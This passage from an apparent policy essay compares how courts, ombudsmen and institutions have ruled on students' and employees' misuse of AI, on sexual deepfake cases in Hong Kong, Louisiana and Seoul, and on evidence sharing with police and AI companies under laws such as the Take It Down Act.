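Evidence of AI use was less of a problem in two cases outside the United States, one of them in India. NYOOOZ's *Delhi High Court backs DTU penalties after four students used AI* (2026) reports that four engineering students at Delhi Technological University used AI tools to get answers in their end-of-term exams. The university cancelled all their papers for that term, gave them F grades and made them register again for every subject the next year. The Delhi High Court dismissed their petitions in a decision reported on 3 December 2026. It distinguished using AI to find answers from merely having a phone.

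The same court had been more lenient earlier in 2026, when no AI was involved. Delhi University accused a law student of reading from a slip of paper in a urinal during an exam, and cancelled all of the student's papers for the semester. Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC reduces punishment against DU law student accused of cheating* reports that the judge set this penalty aside because the university had not proved, even on the balance of probabilities, that the student used the slip to cheat. An Indian university that wants to cancel a student's papers for a whole semester will therefore probably need proof that the student used the device, whereas FIDE could take Shevchenko's title without knowing what he read on his phone.

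The Dubai case concerned a master's student in international dispute resolution law. Ali reports in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* that an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded in February 2024 that AI had generated parts of his thesis and that he had copied other parts without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him. He sued for reinstatement and 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000) in compensation.

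The student lost in the first court in February 2025. The appeal court appointed its own expert, who examined the thesis and found inaccurate or invented legal references, including nonexistent rulings. It upheld the dismissal in July 2026. In his last appeal, the student argued that AI detectors were unreliable, that the expert had exceeded his task by checking the references and that the penalty was excessive. On 29 October the Court of Cassation, Dubai's highest court, rejected the appeal. It held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence.

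The invented rulings gave the university evidence that, unlike a detector score, anyone with access to the law reports could check. A student who cites a judgment that does not exist has also failed at legal research, whether or not a chatbot made it up. But an invented reference may not deserve the same penalty as a thesis written by AI.

### Three complaints to the student ombudsman

In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published summaries of three complaints about AI, two of which it had upheld. It considers whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, and does not usually decide whether the student cheated.

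An autistic student, apparently the one Aformeziem mentions, brought one of the successful complaints. According to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the student gave the panel details of their planning and notes but could not attend because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, decided that large parts were AI-generated and gave it zero. The student appealed, citing the software's earlier mistake about their work, but the university rejected the appeal.

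The OIA was satisfied that the panel had not relied on the software alone, but it upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's notes, shared some of the evidence it relied on, or explained its finding or the penalty. When the university reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes the other successful complaint, from an international student whose university called them to a viva after Turnitin flagged their coursework. The student did not see the evidence beforehand. The examiners asked about the subject but gave the student no chance to explain how they had done the work, and decided that the student did not understand the subject well enough to have written the coursework. The student appealed, saying that a long delay before the viva had affected their memory and that they had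 thought Grammarly was allowed because English was not their first language. The university replied only that "the grounds had not been met". The OIA criticised the university for relying on the viva alone and recommended that it offer to start again.

The OIA rejected the third complaint, described in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). A student admitted in a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, although they had not declared this on the form. The panel also looked at the student's draft notes and their written and spoken answers. The university's AI policy was clear, and the student had been through a misconduct process before. The student complained that they had received no credit for their honesty in the viva, but the OIA found the zero mark proportionate.

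### The Fujifilm developer

Marcus Wibmer, a developer at Fujifilm Data Management Solutions in Sydney for more than ten years, lost his job partly because of AI, though nobody accused him of cheating. Information Age reports that in May a colleague told him that his work had "caused more pain than gain". He replied "far q", which he later called a typo for "far out". Wibmer refused the colleague's offer to apologise.

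He then sent managers a series of long emails he had drafted with AI. His complaint about one remark grew to include sexual harassment, the dress code and an incident from 2019. The company dismissed him in August, calling him "ungovernable", and he challenged the dismissal at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal.

The commission asks whether a dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable". Deputy President Tony Slevin upheld this one. He found the emails combative, repetitive and out of proportion to the original remark, and thought AI had given Wibmer "a false sense of security" about them. Wibmer accepted responsibility for the emails and said he had reviewed and edited them, so he could not easily blame the software. Wibmer had also used AI to prepare his case, which Slevin called "counter-productive".

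Slevin upheld the dismissal because of what Wibmer sent and how he behaved, so the ruling does not show that an employer can dismiss someone just for drafting emails with a chatbot.

### The cases compared

| Case | Main evidence | What the reviewer asked | Result and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby v. Adelphi, New York state court, January 2026 | Turnitin score of 100% | Was the decision arbitrary, or against the university's own rules? | Student won; record cleared |
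| Yang, federal court, October 2025 | Graders' judgement, ChatGPT comparison, testimony | Was the decision grossly arbitrary? Did he get notice and a hearing? | Dismissed |
| Yang, Minnesota Court of Appeals, February 2026 | The same | Did substantial evidence and a fair procedure support it? | Expulsion upheld |
| Rignol v. Yale, federal court | GPTZero, ChatGPT comparison | No ruling yet on Yale's conduct | Injunction refused; pending in August 2026 |
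| Doe v. University of Michigan, federal court | Instructor's judgement, AI comparison | No ruling yet on the university's conduct | Injunction refused; pending in July 2026 |
| Four engineering students, Delhi High Court, December 2026 | Use of AI tools in exams | Did they use AI or merely have a phone? | Penalties upheld |
| Master's thesis, Dubai Court of Cassation, October 2026 | Invented rulings, copied text, signs of AI | Was the dismissal lawful on all the evidence? | Dismissal upheld |
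| Autistic student, OIA | Software, comparison with other essays | Was the process fair and the decision reasonable? | Upheld; university later cleared the student |
| International student, OIA | Turnitin, viva | The same | Upheld; OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| Dissertation student, OIA | Admission, notes, answers | The same | Rejected |
| Wibmer v. Fujifilm, Fair Work Commission | His emails and his own account | Was the dismissal harsh, unjust or unreasonable? | Dismissal upheld |

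### Which defects overturn a decision

In all three cases that students won, the decision-makers had failed to deal with something the student put forward. LaCombe ignored the contrary detector results, one English panel did not address the student's planning notes, and another university gave no real answer about Grammarly. A panel can easily avoid this mistake by listing the student's points and writing a sentence or two on why it accepts or rejects each one.

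Secret evidence was a problem in both complaints the OIA upheld. Universities were also faulted for breaking their own procedures. Adelphi denied Newby his adviser, and the international student's university skipped the discussion its rules required. An appeal must also be a genuine review of the decision. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) advises private schools in California to give appeals to someone who took no part in the original decision.

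Smaller defects do not seem to matter if the student had a fair chance overall. The Minnesota court accepted time limits and a late link after Yang had had months of notice. It might well have taken the late link more seriously if Yang had first heard of the AI evidence a week before the hearing.

Steptoe contrasts Newby's case, where the professor used a detector, with Yang's, where the graders used their own judgement. Procedure probably explains the results better, because Minnesota gave Yang a hearing with witnesses, while Adelphi handled Newby's case almost entirely by email.

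None of these rulings settles whether a university may find a student guilty on a detector score alone if it otherwise treats the student fairly. Adelphi came closest to relying only on a score, but it had made several other mistakes. The Minnesota panel disclaimed its detector evidence, and the Dubai court had the invented rulings as evidence. If a panel held a full hearing but its only evidence was a 92% score, the student would probably win before the OIA, which requires evidence and not just suspicion. An American court could rule either way, because a judge might decide that a reasonable panel was entitled to believe the software.

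### How far reviewers defer on the facts

American courts deferred most to disciplinary panels. The federal judge in Yang's case thought courts should interfere with academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. The state court examined the record more closely but asked only whether the panel could reasonably have believed the graders.

Suppose a panel follows a perfect procedure and convicts 100 students, 20 of whom are innocent. A court that reviews only procedure will uphold all 100 decisions, while one that also asks whether the evidence was substantial may overturn a few of the weakest. To correct most of the mistakes, a reviewer would have to weigh the evidence again.

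Judges have a sensible reason to hold back in disputes about academic quality, since they can't mark a doctoral exam in health economics. That reason is weaker when the question is whether somebody pasted text from a chatbot, because courts routinely decide what a person did. The Dubai appeal court appointed an expert to read the thesis. The Fair Work Commission decides for itself whether an employee did what the employer alleges, whereas a British tribunal asks only whether the employer reasonably believed it.

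Reviewers differ on penalties as well. Indian courts may uphold a finding but reduce the punishment. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court reduces punishment of DTU student found guilty* describes an earlier case that did not involve AI, in which the Supreme Court let a student at the same Delhi university continue his course instead of losing a year. The OIA wants universities to explain why they chose one penalty over another. The Minnesota court was satisfied that the code allowed expulsion and the panel had given reasons for it.

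Deference matters less if a review is cheap and gets the case reconsidered. Complaining to the OIA is free for students, and one complaint led a university to clear a student after finding them guilty and rejecting their appeal. In the United States, a student usually has to sue. EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University* reports that Newby's family spent more than $100,000 to overturn a decision whose penalty was a workshop. Few families could afford that, so the university's own appeal will be the last one most accused American students get.

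## Are the penalties consistent and proportionate?

In the same academic year, Adelphi ordered Orion Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a law student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) who had made fake sexual images of at least 20 women received a warning letter.

### The warning letter in Hong Kong

In February 2025 the student's girlfriend was using his computer, with his permission, when she found a folder of more than 700 files. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that it held 25 subfolders, each labelled with a woman's name, and that the oldest files dated from May 2024. Most of the women were fellow law students, and others were his secondary school teachers or primary school schoolmates. Fung (2025) reports in *Was it illegal?* that the files included ordinary photos he had copied from social media, so there were fewer fakes than many headlines suggested. He admitted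 making the fakes with free online AI software, and nobody alleged that he had shared them.

The women took the case to HKU in March. After consulting lawyers, HKU told them he had not broken the University Ordinance, the law that governs the university. One woman told AFP that staff had ruled out a disciplinary committee hearing, The Standard's *AI porn victims see Hong Kong unprepared for threat* reports. HKU put the warning letter in his internal file and had him apologise. His apology was 60 words long, and The Standard found that most victims thought it insincere. HKU said it had adjusted classes to help the women, but Yu's *Hong Kong Law Students Pursue Justice Against AI Deepfakes* reports that they shared classrooms with him for weeks and got a separate session only for the last class of the semester.

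On 12 July three of the women published their account on Instagram. *Hong Kong student AI porn case sparks law review pledge*, by Ma and Yiu, reports that the women wanted a committee hearing and "more permanent and substantial" consequences. The public reaction was fierce, and within three days Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, had told the university to deal seriously with the matter. On 17 July the University of Hong Kong said that the letter and apology were "not a closure to the case", that its review continued and that the student had withdrawn from a year-long exchange abroad. The women also faced hostility, with commenters telling one of them that she was ruining the student's future and should apologise to him.

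No official inquiry appears to have led to a punishment. CBS News' *AI-generated porn scandal rocks University of Hong Kong* reported that the privacy commissioner opened a criminal investigation in July 2025. But the offence it mentioned was disclosing personal data with intent to cause harm, which hardly fits someone who kept the images to himself. By January 2026 the commissioner had taken no further action because no victim would provide information, according to a lawmaker's question printed in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ2*. The Equal Opportunities Commission told the women in September 2025 that their case did not meet the legal definition of sexual harassment. HKU does not seem to have announced any result of its review.

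HKU's legal advice may have been correct, but if so, its rules were badly drafted. Its Faculty of Science warns students that misusing AI in coursework is academic misconduct. An amended university statute, which Yeung describes in *HKU changing student rules to prevent harm to its reputation*, allows a fine, suspension or expulsion for harming the university's reputation. By HKU's own reading, then, it could discipline a student for submitting a chatbot's essay or for harming its reputation, but not for making pornography of his classmates. Hong Kong Metropolitan University's *Regulations Governing Academic Integrity and Student Discipline* require students to respect other people's dignity, privacy and personal data, and a student who did this could easily have been charged under that rule.

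The committee could also have settled the legal question itself. Under the University of Hong Kong's *Disciplinary Committee Regulations*, the Vice-Chancellor has "absolute discretion" over whether to bring a charge. If he does, the student may hire a lawyer and argue that the committee, made up of three teachers and two students, has no jurisdiction, and the committee rules on that argument. Here officials decided the question in private, and the women had no chance to respond to the legal advice.

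### The girl on the school bus

Six weeks after the Hong Kong women went public, a school in Louisiana punished a 13-year-old girl far more severely than HKU had punished the law student, though she was one of the people shown in the fake images in the Louisiana case.

The Associated Press report *13-year-old girl attacked a boy showing an AI-generated nude image* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) gives the fullest account. At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, the girl and two friends told the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux that boys were sharing AI-made nudes of girls. The images were on Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after people view them. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, and no pupil admitted anything. The principal, Danielle Coriell, doubted that the images existed and later said, "Kids lie a lot."

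That afternoon the girl got on the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She slapped him, hit him again and asked why she was the only one doing it. Two classmates joined in, and she climbed over a seat, punched him and stomped on him. Somebody posted a video of the fight on Facebook.

The school district sent her to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days, a full semester. A panel agreed at a hearing three weeks later, although she had no disciplinary record. That day the sheriff's department charged one boy with ten counts of unlawfully spreading AI-made images, and in December it charged a second boy with the same offences. It decided not to charge her, citing the "totality of the circumstances".

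Her lawyers appealed, and the school board heard the case seven weeks after the panel did. By then she was in therapy for depression and had fallen behind, and the district wanted to keep her at the alternative school for another 12 weeks. The superintendent, Jarod Martin, told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". The board let her return at once, on probation until 29 January, with no sports or dances. It kept the expulsion on her record, according to her family and earlier reports cited by KPEL, a local radio station. The family said it would sue the district in federal court, but no such suit appears to be public. In March 2026 the family was backing two state bills on AI images of children, though its lawyer said software companies should be liable as well (Curtis, 2026, *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*).

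The district denies that it ignored the girls. The attack was serious, and a school has to respond when a pupil beats another and encourages others to join in. Expelling the girl for a semester still looks excessive for a first offence that followed a day of humiliation she had asked adults to stop. The first panel could have taken that day into account, as board member Henry Lafont did when he said he disliked much of the video but was trying to consider "what she went through all day".

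Nobody outside the district can say whether it punished the boys more lightly. The principal refused to discuss their discipline at the hearing, and the district cited federal privacy law.

### Similar conduct, different penalties

The closest match to the Hong Kong case is in South Korea. *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* (Park, 2026) reports that a Seoul court jailed a Chinese student in September 2026 for making more than 1,100 sexual deepfakes. He had used the faces of seven colleagues and acquaintances. Prosecutors asked for three years, but the court took account of his guilty plea and compensation, according to *南韓法院判處中國留學生 因製作逾千條AI換臉色情片監禁18個月* (星島日報, 2026). Both men were students who targeted people they knew, and both admitted it. Creating such images was a crime in South Korea but not in Hong Kong.

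Penalties also differ between schools. *A teen boy has been removed from school after fake images* (Scolforo, 2024) describes a private school in Pennsylvania where a boy had to leave after fake nudes of female pupils appeared in a chat room, and the school's leaders left too.

Using AI in a test has brought an equally wide range of penalties.

| Who decided | What the person did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
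| Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland | Answered 27 questions in an employer's training test with Copilot | Reprimand, without a fine or publication of the name |
| KPMG Australia | Uploaded a manual to an AI tool during a training test | Fine of more than A$10,000 and a retake |
| Association of Taxation Technicians | Used AI in a professional exam | Two-year censure and £5,386 in costs |
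| Delhi Technological University | Got answers from AI in end-of-term exams | All that term's papers cancelled |
| University of Minnesota | Used AI in a doctoral exam | Expulsion, which also cost the student his right to stay in the country |
| International Chess Federation (FIDE) | Under-18 player hid a phone showing his game in his shoe | Two-year worldwide ban |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because an internal training test matters less than an exam that qualifies someone to practise. But that difference does not explain why the tax student was censured over a professional exam while the Delhi students lost a term's work.

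Whether the accused confessed explains some of the remaining difference in penalties. The Scottish trainee confessed early, while the Minnesota student denied everything. English criminal courts cap the reduction for the earliest guilty plea at one third, and the gap between a reprimand and expulsion is far wider than that. A university that greatly reduces penalties for confessing puts pressure on innocent students to confess. FIDE's appeal panel, by contrast, relied on Kirill Shevchenko's confession when it took away his title.

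Statistics on penalties are scarce. London South Bank University penalised 14 students in AI cases in 2024-25 and expelled none, so Minnesota's decision may be unusual, but one university's figures aren't enough to establish that. Penalties in England's school exams are easier to check. The exam boards publish a table of typical penalties for each kind of cheating, from a warning to a ban on entering exams, and Ofqual publishes the number of penalties and malpractice cases. If its 2025 counts cover the same exams, students lost a whole qualification in about 22% of cases.

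Most universities publish a list of possible penalties, which tells a student much less. The University of Auckland's *Statute for Student Discipline* (2023) allows its committee to impose a reprimand, a fine of up to NZ$5,000 or a suspension, among other penalties, for a breach of any rule. The University of Hong Kong's statute (1989) capped fines at HK$750, and the only penalty between a fine and suspension was the loss of university privileges. With so few penalties between a small fine and suspension, a committee will tend to be either too lenient or too harsh.

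### Why similar cases end differently

Vague or missing rules leave officials to improvise. Louisiana's Lafourche Parish district was only starting to write AI policies in 2025, its existing guidance mainly concerned schoolwork, and its cyberbullying lessons dated from 2018. But an ordinary ban on sexual harassment covers fake nudes without mentioning AI, as long as it plainly includes images that the victim has not been sent.

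Discretion matters most before any hearing, because a Vice-Chancellor who decides not to bring a charge, or a lecturer who quietly marks an essay down, may leave no record to compare with the next case. A panel's decision can at least be appealed if it is too harsh.

The standing of the accused can also affect the penalty. In July 2026, Hong Kong's chief justice decided to reprimand High Court judge Wilson Chan for plagiarism for the second time since 2023, in a case that did not involve AI. Chan had copied large parts of lawyers' submissions into a judgment, according to *Hong Kong High Court judge Wilson Chan to be reprimanded again for plagiarism* (Mycroft, 2026). A student who copied twice would usually expect a harsher penalty. Legal systems deliberately make judges hard to punish so that governments can't remove them for their rulings, but universities and leagues have no comparable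 reason to be lenient with star researchers or professional athletes.

Publicity had opposite effects in the two deepfake cases. HKU reopened contact with the women after they posted on Instagram. In Louisiana, the public saw the girl's punches on Facebook but not the images that provoked them. *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office, 2025), a joint statement with the school district, describes overwhelming outrage and a demand to hold the fighters accountable. The same video led detectives to seek search warrants, and their searches turned up fake nudes of eight girls and two adults, so the boys might never have faced charges without the fight.

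### Remedies and what they cost

A published penalty scale would let members see in advance what penalty a breach is likely to bring. British researchers produced a points scale for plagiarism in 2010 that counted earlier offences, how much the student had copied, their year of study and any attempt to hide it. A scale for deepfakes would be harder to write. It might give 10 points for each person depicted, double the total if the images were shared and take off a third for an admission. The Hong Kong student, with 25 named folders, would then score about 167. Someone who sent one fake nude to the victim's whole year group and denied it would score 20, though that victim may have suffered more than any of the 25 women. Panels therefore need to be able to depart from the scale if they give written reasons.

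Publishing anonymised decisions would let outsiders check whether panels follow the scale. HKU could do this with little extra work, because its committee already receives a list of earlier guilty findings before it sets a new penalty. The list gives the year, the offence, the student's course and the penalty. The main risk is to privacy. A university with seven faculties and three years of study has 21 combinations of the two, while London South Bank penalised 14 AI cases in a year, so publishing both details could identify people. Grouping several years together and leaving out the faculty would reduce that risk.

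Many institutions publish less than this. City University of Hong Kong disciplined students over indecent behaviour at an orientation camp in September 2026 and declared "zero tolerance". It did not disclose the penalties, to protect the students' privacy, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported, so the public cannot tell whether they were expelled or reprimanded. The Medical Council of Hong Kong's *Disciplinary Inquiry* (2025), by contrast, names the doctor, the charge and the panel members. Naming a doctor helps patients choose one, but the public gains very little from the name of a student who misused a chatbot.

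Independent panels cost more, since outsiders need training and usually payment. They would also have made no difference at HKU unless they could review the decision not to charge. A cheaper option would be to have one outsider review such decisions only when the alleged misuse harmed another person. Few AI cases involve such harm, because most concern coursework.

Complainants seldom have a right of appeal. HKU's regulations set out how an accused student can appeal but give a complainant no way to challenge a refusal to charge. If a charge fails, the committee may also report to the Vice-Chancellor on the complainant's motives. At American schools and colleges covered by Title IX, when someone makes a formal complaint of sexual harassment, both sides must be told the outcome, including any penalty, and both may appeal. In the Louisiana case, the girl's lawyers never learned what discipline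 the boys received, but Hollingsworth and Brook do not mention a formal complaint. In England, a student who thinks a university mishandled their report of misconduct can complain to the student ombudsman.

Much of the burden of such appeals falls on the accused, who may wait months for a second decision after a panel has cleared them. Title IX limits this burden by requiring schools to offer appeals only on grounds such as new evidence, bias or a procedural error that affected the result. Speed matters just as much when the accused appeals. The Louisiana girl won most of what she wanted on appeal, but only after more than ten weeks out of her school. Unless a pupil is dangerous, a school could put the penalty on hold until the appeal is over.

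### How the four views fare

The case for institutions acting first is reasonably strong for cheating. Penalties vary more than they should, but many are mild, and professional bodies and exam boards have shown that they can publish the reasons for penalties or the total number. Institutions have a poor record on sexual deepfakes. One university found that none of its rules applied, and one school punished a victim before establishing what the boys involved had done.

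Public authorities did better in Louisiana, where the sheriff charged the boys and not the girl, and in Seoul, where the court set a sentence in public after hearing both sides. In Hong Kong they achieved nothing, because the law did not forbid what the student had done.

The girl had the lawyers, hearing and appeal that supporters of court-like safeguards want, and the appeal corrected the worst of the penalty. HKU's rules also offered the accused student generous protection on paper. Neither case supports safeguards designed only for the accused. The women in Hong Kong needed a right to an independent review of the decision not to charge.

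That supports dividing enforcement, as long as the law requires at least one body to act. In Hong Kong, a university, a privacy regulator and an equality commission were already involved, and each had a reason to stop.

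## How institutions work with police, platforms and AI companies

A university may hold a student's emails while the police hold his phone and an AI company holds his chats. Dividing enforcement among them works only if each can lawfully share what the others need.

### What institutions must report

In England and most of the United States, people generally have no duty to report a crime. If a student makes a sexual deepfake of an adult classmate, many universities let her decide whether to report him to the police, because she may not want an investigation. If a British university does go to the police, data protection law lets it hand over his details without telling him first when a warning would harm the investigation.

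American law is stricter about student records. Schools and universities that take federal education money normally need consent, a subpoena or an emergency before they can give police a student's disciplinary file. A lecturer can still describe what she saw, because the law covers only records.

Crimes against children are the main exception. Every US state requires teachers to report suspected child abuse, but some of these laws mainly cover abuse by parents and carers. The Pennsylvania private school whose pupils found fake nudes in a chat room had received a tip in November 2023, months before police began investigating. The county prosecutor charged two boys but concluded that state law had not required the school to report.

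### The Australian guide for schools

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gave schools a step-by-step guide to handling deepfakes because it thought schools were not always reporting them. It says it received more than twice as many reports of digitally altered intimate images from people under 18 over 18 months as in the previous seven years combined. Four in five of these reports involved female targets.

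eSafety tells schools to look after the pupils or staff in the images and to report any possible crime to the local police. The school or family should then contact eSafety, which can order a platform to remove the images, normally within 24 hours. It has put its success rate as high as 98%, though its figure for a recent full year was lower.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Melbourne tells her year head that boys are passing round a fake nude of her in a group chat. The school calls her parents, finds her a counsellor and keeps the boys away from her. It then rings the police before questioning anyone. Meanwhile, the year head writes down the account names, the web address and the times, because on an app such as Snapchat the image may disappear before an officer arrives. The year head then sends the address to eSafety and asks the police when the school may interview the boys.

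Making or sharing a sexual image of a child is a crime even for someone who means to help, and a teacher who emails one to the headteacher as evidence has shared it. Official advice to schools in England is that staff should never copy, print or forward such an image.

### How an internal search can spoil evidence

Opening a file can change the record of when it was last used. If a school technician clicks through 40 images on a pupil's laptop, the laptop may record all 40 as opened on the afternoon of the search, and a defence lawyer can suggest that the technician put them there. Someone can also remotely erase a phone that stays online.

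A forensic examiner avoids altering the original disk by working on an exact copy. The examiner calculates a long number, called a hash, from the contents of each disk. If anyone changes even one character on the copy, its hash will almost certainly no longer match the original's. A school without an examiner is better off locking the device away, recording who has handled it and giving it to the police.

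An early interview can do as much damage as a clumsy search, because a boy who learns that the school suspects him can delete his account at the next break.

In the United States, the limits on a search also depend on who carries it out. Under *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), public school staff need reasonable grounds, but not a warrant, to search a pupil. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private school that acts on its own initiative. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), if the private school's head finds three fake nudes on a phone, police can look at those three without a warrant but generally need one to search the rest of the phone. If the police asked the head to search, a court may treat the head as their agent.

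### Whether to pause discipline

Universities UK, which represents British vice-chancellors, advised in 2016 that a university should normally suspend its disciplinary process until the criminal case ends, while still taking precautions such as keeping two students apart. An accused student can then stay silent without losing the internal case. The victim also avoids giving two accounts, which a defence lawyer could search for inconsistencies.

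In the English case *North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust v Gregg* (2019), by contrast, the Court of Appeal let a hospital continue disciplinary proceedings against a doctor whom police were investigating over patients' deaths. The court held that an employer does not usually have to wait for the police, and that judges should intervene only if there is a real danger of injustice in the criminal case. In the United States, Title IX allows a temporary but not an open-ended delay for a police investigation.

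If an institution waits for a charge, which can take most of a year, a final-year student may graduate first. The institution can often reduce the conflict by splitting the case. For example, if its logs show that an employee used a work computer to make a fake nude of a colleague, it can discipline him at once for misusing the computer, without questioning him about the image. It can leave the question of who shared the image online until the police have finished.

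An acquittal does not settle the internal case, because a panel needs less proof than a jury. A conviction usually does.

### When compelled statements reach prosecutors

If Baltimore County's school system had ordered Dazhon Darien to explain his AI searches or lose his job, the *Garrity* rule would have barred prosecutors from using his answers against him. They might also have had to prove that their other evidence, including whatever they found on his phone, came from a source other than those answers. The Supreme Court set that requirement in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), and it can ruin a prosecution if detectives have read the compelled interview. Many American police forces therefore separate the officers who conduct disciplinary interviews from those who investigate the crime.

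Staff of a private company get the same protection only if the government is behind the threat. In 2006 a New York judge excluded statements by two people from KPMG's American firm because the government had pressed KPMG to make them talk. In 2019 another judge found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their inquiry to Deutsche Bank. The bank's lawyers had interviewed a trader who would have lost his job if he had refused. She treated the interviews as compelled but left his conviction in place because she found that prosecutors had not used them. An appeal court later overturned the conviction for other reasons.

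Sports federations are mostly private too, so if an American player surrenders a phone to keep his licence, the FBI may end up with it. English judges have more discretion and can exclude a statement if using it would make the trial unfair. In any country, an investigator should tell the member before the interview who else may see the answers. Some members will then refuse to speak, which is a real drawback, but a member who finds out afterwards will warn colleagues not to cooperate.

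### What the police may tell the institution

Police can share evidence even when they bring no charge. In 1999 the Court of Appeal in England allowed Sussex police to give a nurse's interview to the nursing regulator after they had decided not to prosecute her. The judges thought police should normally tell people before sharing such evidence, so that they can object in court. Police in England and Wales may also warn an employer before any conviction if there is a pressing social need, for example when a teacher is arrested for making sexual images of children.

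American federal prosecutors have less freedom to share evidence, because they must keep secret most of what is presented to a grand jury. A league may know that the FBI is investigating one of its players but learn the details only when prosecutors publish the charges.

### Who can obtain account records

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes one set of rules for governments that want users' records (OpenAI, 2026) and another for requests in private lawsuits (OpenAI, 2026).

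| Who asks in the United States | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Police, for account details | Subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Police, for the chats themselves | Warrant or equivalent |
| Police, in an emergency | An explanation of the danger to life or risk of serious injury, and why there is no time for legal process |
| A party to a lawsuit | Subpoena or order from a California court, or one that such a court has recognised |
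| A university or employer with no lawsuit | No published route |

A request to OpenAI for user data must identify the account, for example by email address. OpenAI warns that a name, phone number or IP address may not be enough. It may also refuse a litigant who has not first tried to get the data from the opposing party. Yale got access to a student's devices from the student himself, but only after he sued.

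In the lecture *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under the US Stored Communications Act. If she is right, police need a warrant for them. A university probably couldn't get them from the AI company even with a civil subpoena, because courts have found no exception in the Act for private litigants. Its best source is the student, who can download the chats and show them to a disciplinary panel. A university that supplies the accounts may already have access to the logs, depending on its contract.

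Police requests are still rare for a service used by more than a tenth of the world's population. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for chats between January and June 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75.

Institutions that suspect a serious crime should call the police early, because OpenAI may not keep the records otherwise. Police can have them preserved for 90 days and then for another 90. The median time to charge for a sexual offence in England and Wales is well over 180 days, so detectives need to get their warrant long before they are ready to charge anyone.

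### The US Take It Down Act

In the United States, a victim who wants an image removed no longer has to wait for any of this. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, created a crime and required platforms to remove images at a victim's request. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, describe the crime as "knowingly publishing" intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic.

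For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that a reasonable person could not tell the image from a real one, that it was not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Making an image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

The platform's duty took effect a year later. As Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains, a website or app that hosts users' posts must let people report such images, and must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown must make the request or authorise someone else to do so. A school can therefore fill in the form for a pupil's family, but only with their authorisation.

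The 48-hour limit would have done little for the girl on the Louisiana school bus, because she saw a boy showing the images on the same day she reported them. The duty helps more when images stay on a public site for months, as the first ones did in the Australian regulator's case against Anthony Rotondo.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned before the Act passed that platforms would delete lawful posts to meet the deadline. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to appeal. Someone could make a false complaint about a real news photograph and probably face no penalty, while a platform that rejected a valid complaint could face a large one.

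The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces platforms' duty under the Take It Down Act. It opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them (FTC, 2026). The week before, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026).

The FTC then wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each ignored request as a violation, a site that ignored 100 requests could owe up to about $5.3 million. The letters were warnings and did not establish that any company had broken the law. The FTC objected that the sites had no process for removal requests, which a site could fix by adding a form while still making the images.

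### The Australian Football League and Sportsbet

A league can also act against an outsider that wants to keep doing business with it. In October 2026 the Australian Football League (AFL) told Sportsbet, its official betting partner, to stop using players in AI-generated social media posts without their permission. One video showed a fake Lachie Neale, a star who had moved to Collingwood, accepting an award and thanking himself in the words of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Bot Mutiny's *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Stop Using Players in AI-Generated Videos Without Permission* (2026) summarises the original report by Guardian Australia.

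The players' union had complained to the league the previous week that the videos broke the players' collective agreement, which lets Sportsbet use their images without permission only in certain circumstances. The 2023 to 2027 agreement does not mention AI. The AFL told Sportsbet to delete the videos, and *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Remove AI Videos of Players* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Sportsbet did so.

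The videos came down from Instagram without a court, the police or a deepfake law. Sportsbet had a strong reason to obey the league because it was the league's official partner. But the league deserves only part of the credit, since the union had to raise the matter first and the videos came down on the afternoon after the newspaper contacted Sportsbet.

The AFL has no such power over the people behind two supposed fan pages on Facebook. Banfield (2026), in *Western Bulldogs inundated by wave of AI-generated disinformation*, reports that the pages, apparently run from overseas, posted an invented story that a former player was fighting for his life after a shooting, with an AI-generated image of the scuffle. The pages sell nothing that needs the league's consent, so the league can only ask Facebook to act.

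Players in Britain might instead complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, but it may not address consent. When it took up complaints about a betting firm's AI video of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold, the issue was whether he would strongly appeal to under-18s, not whether he had consented.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

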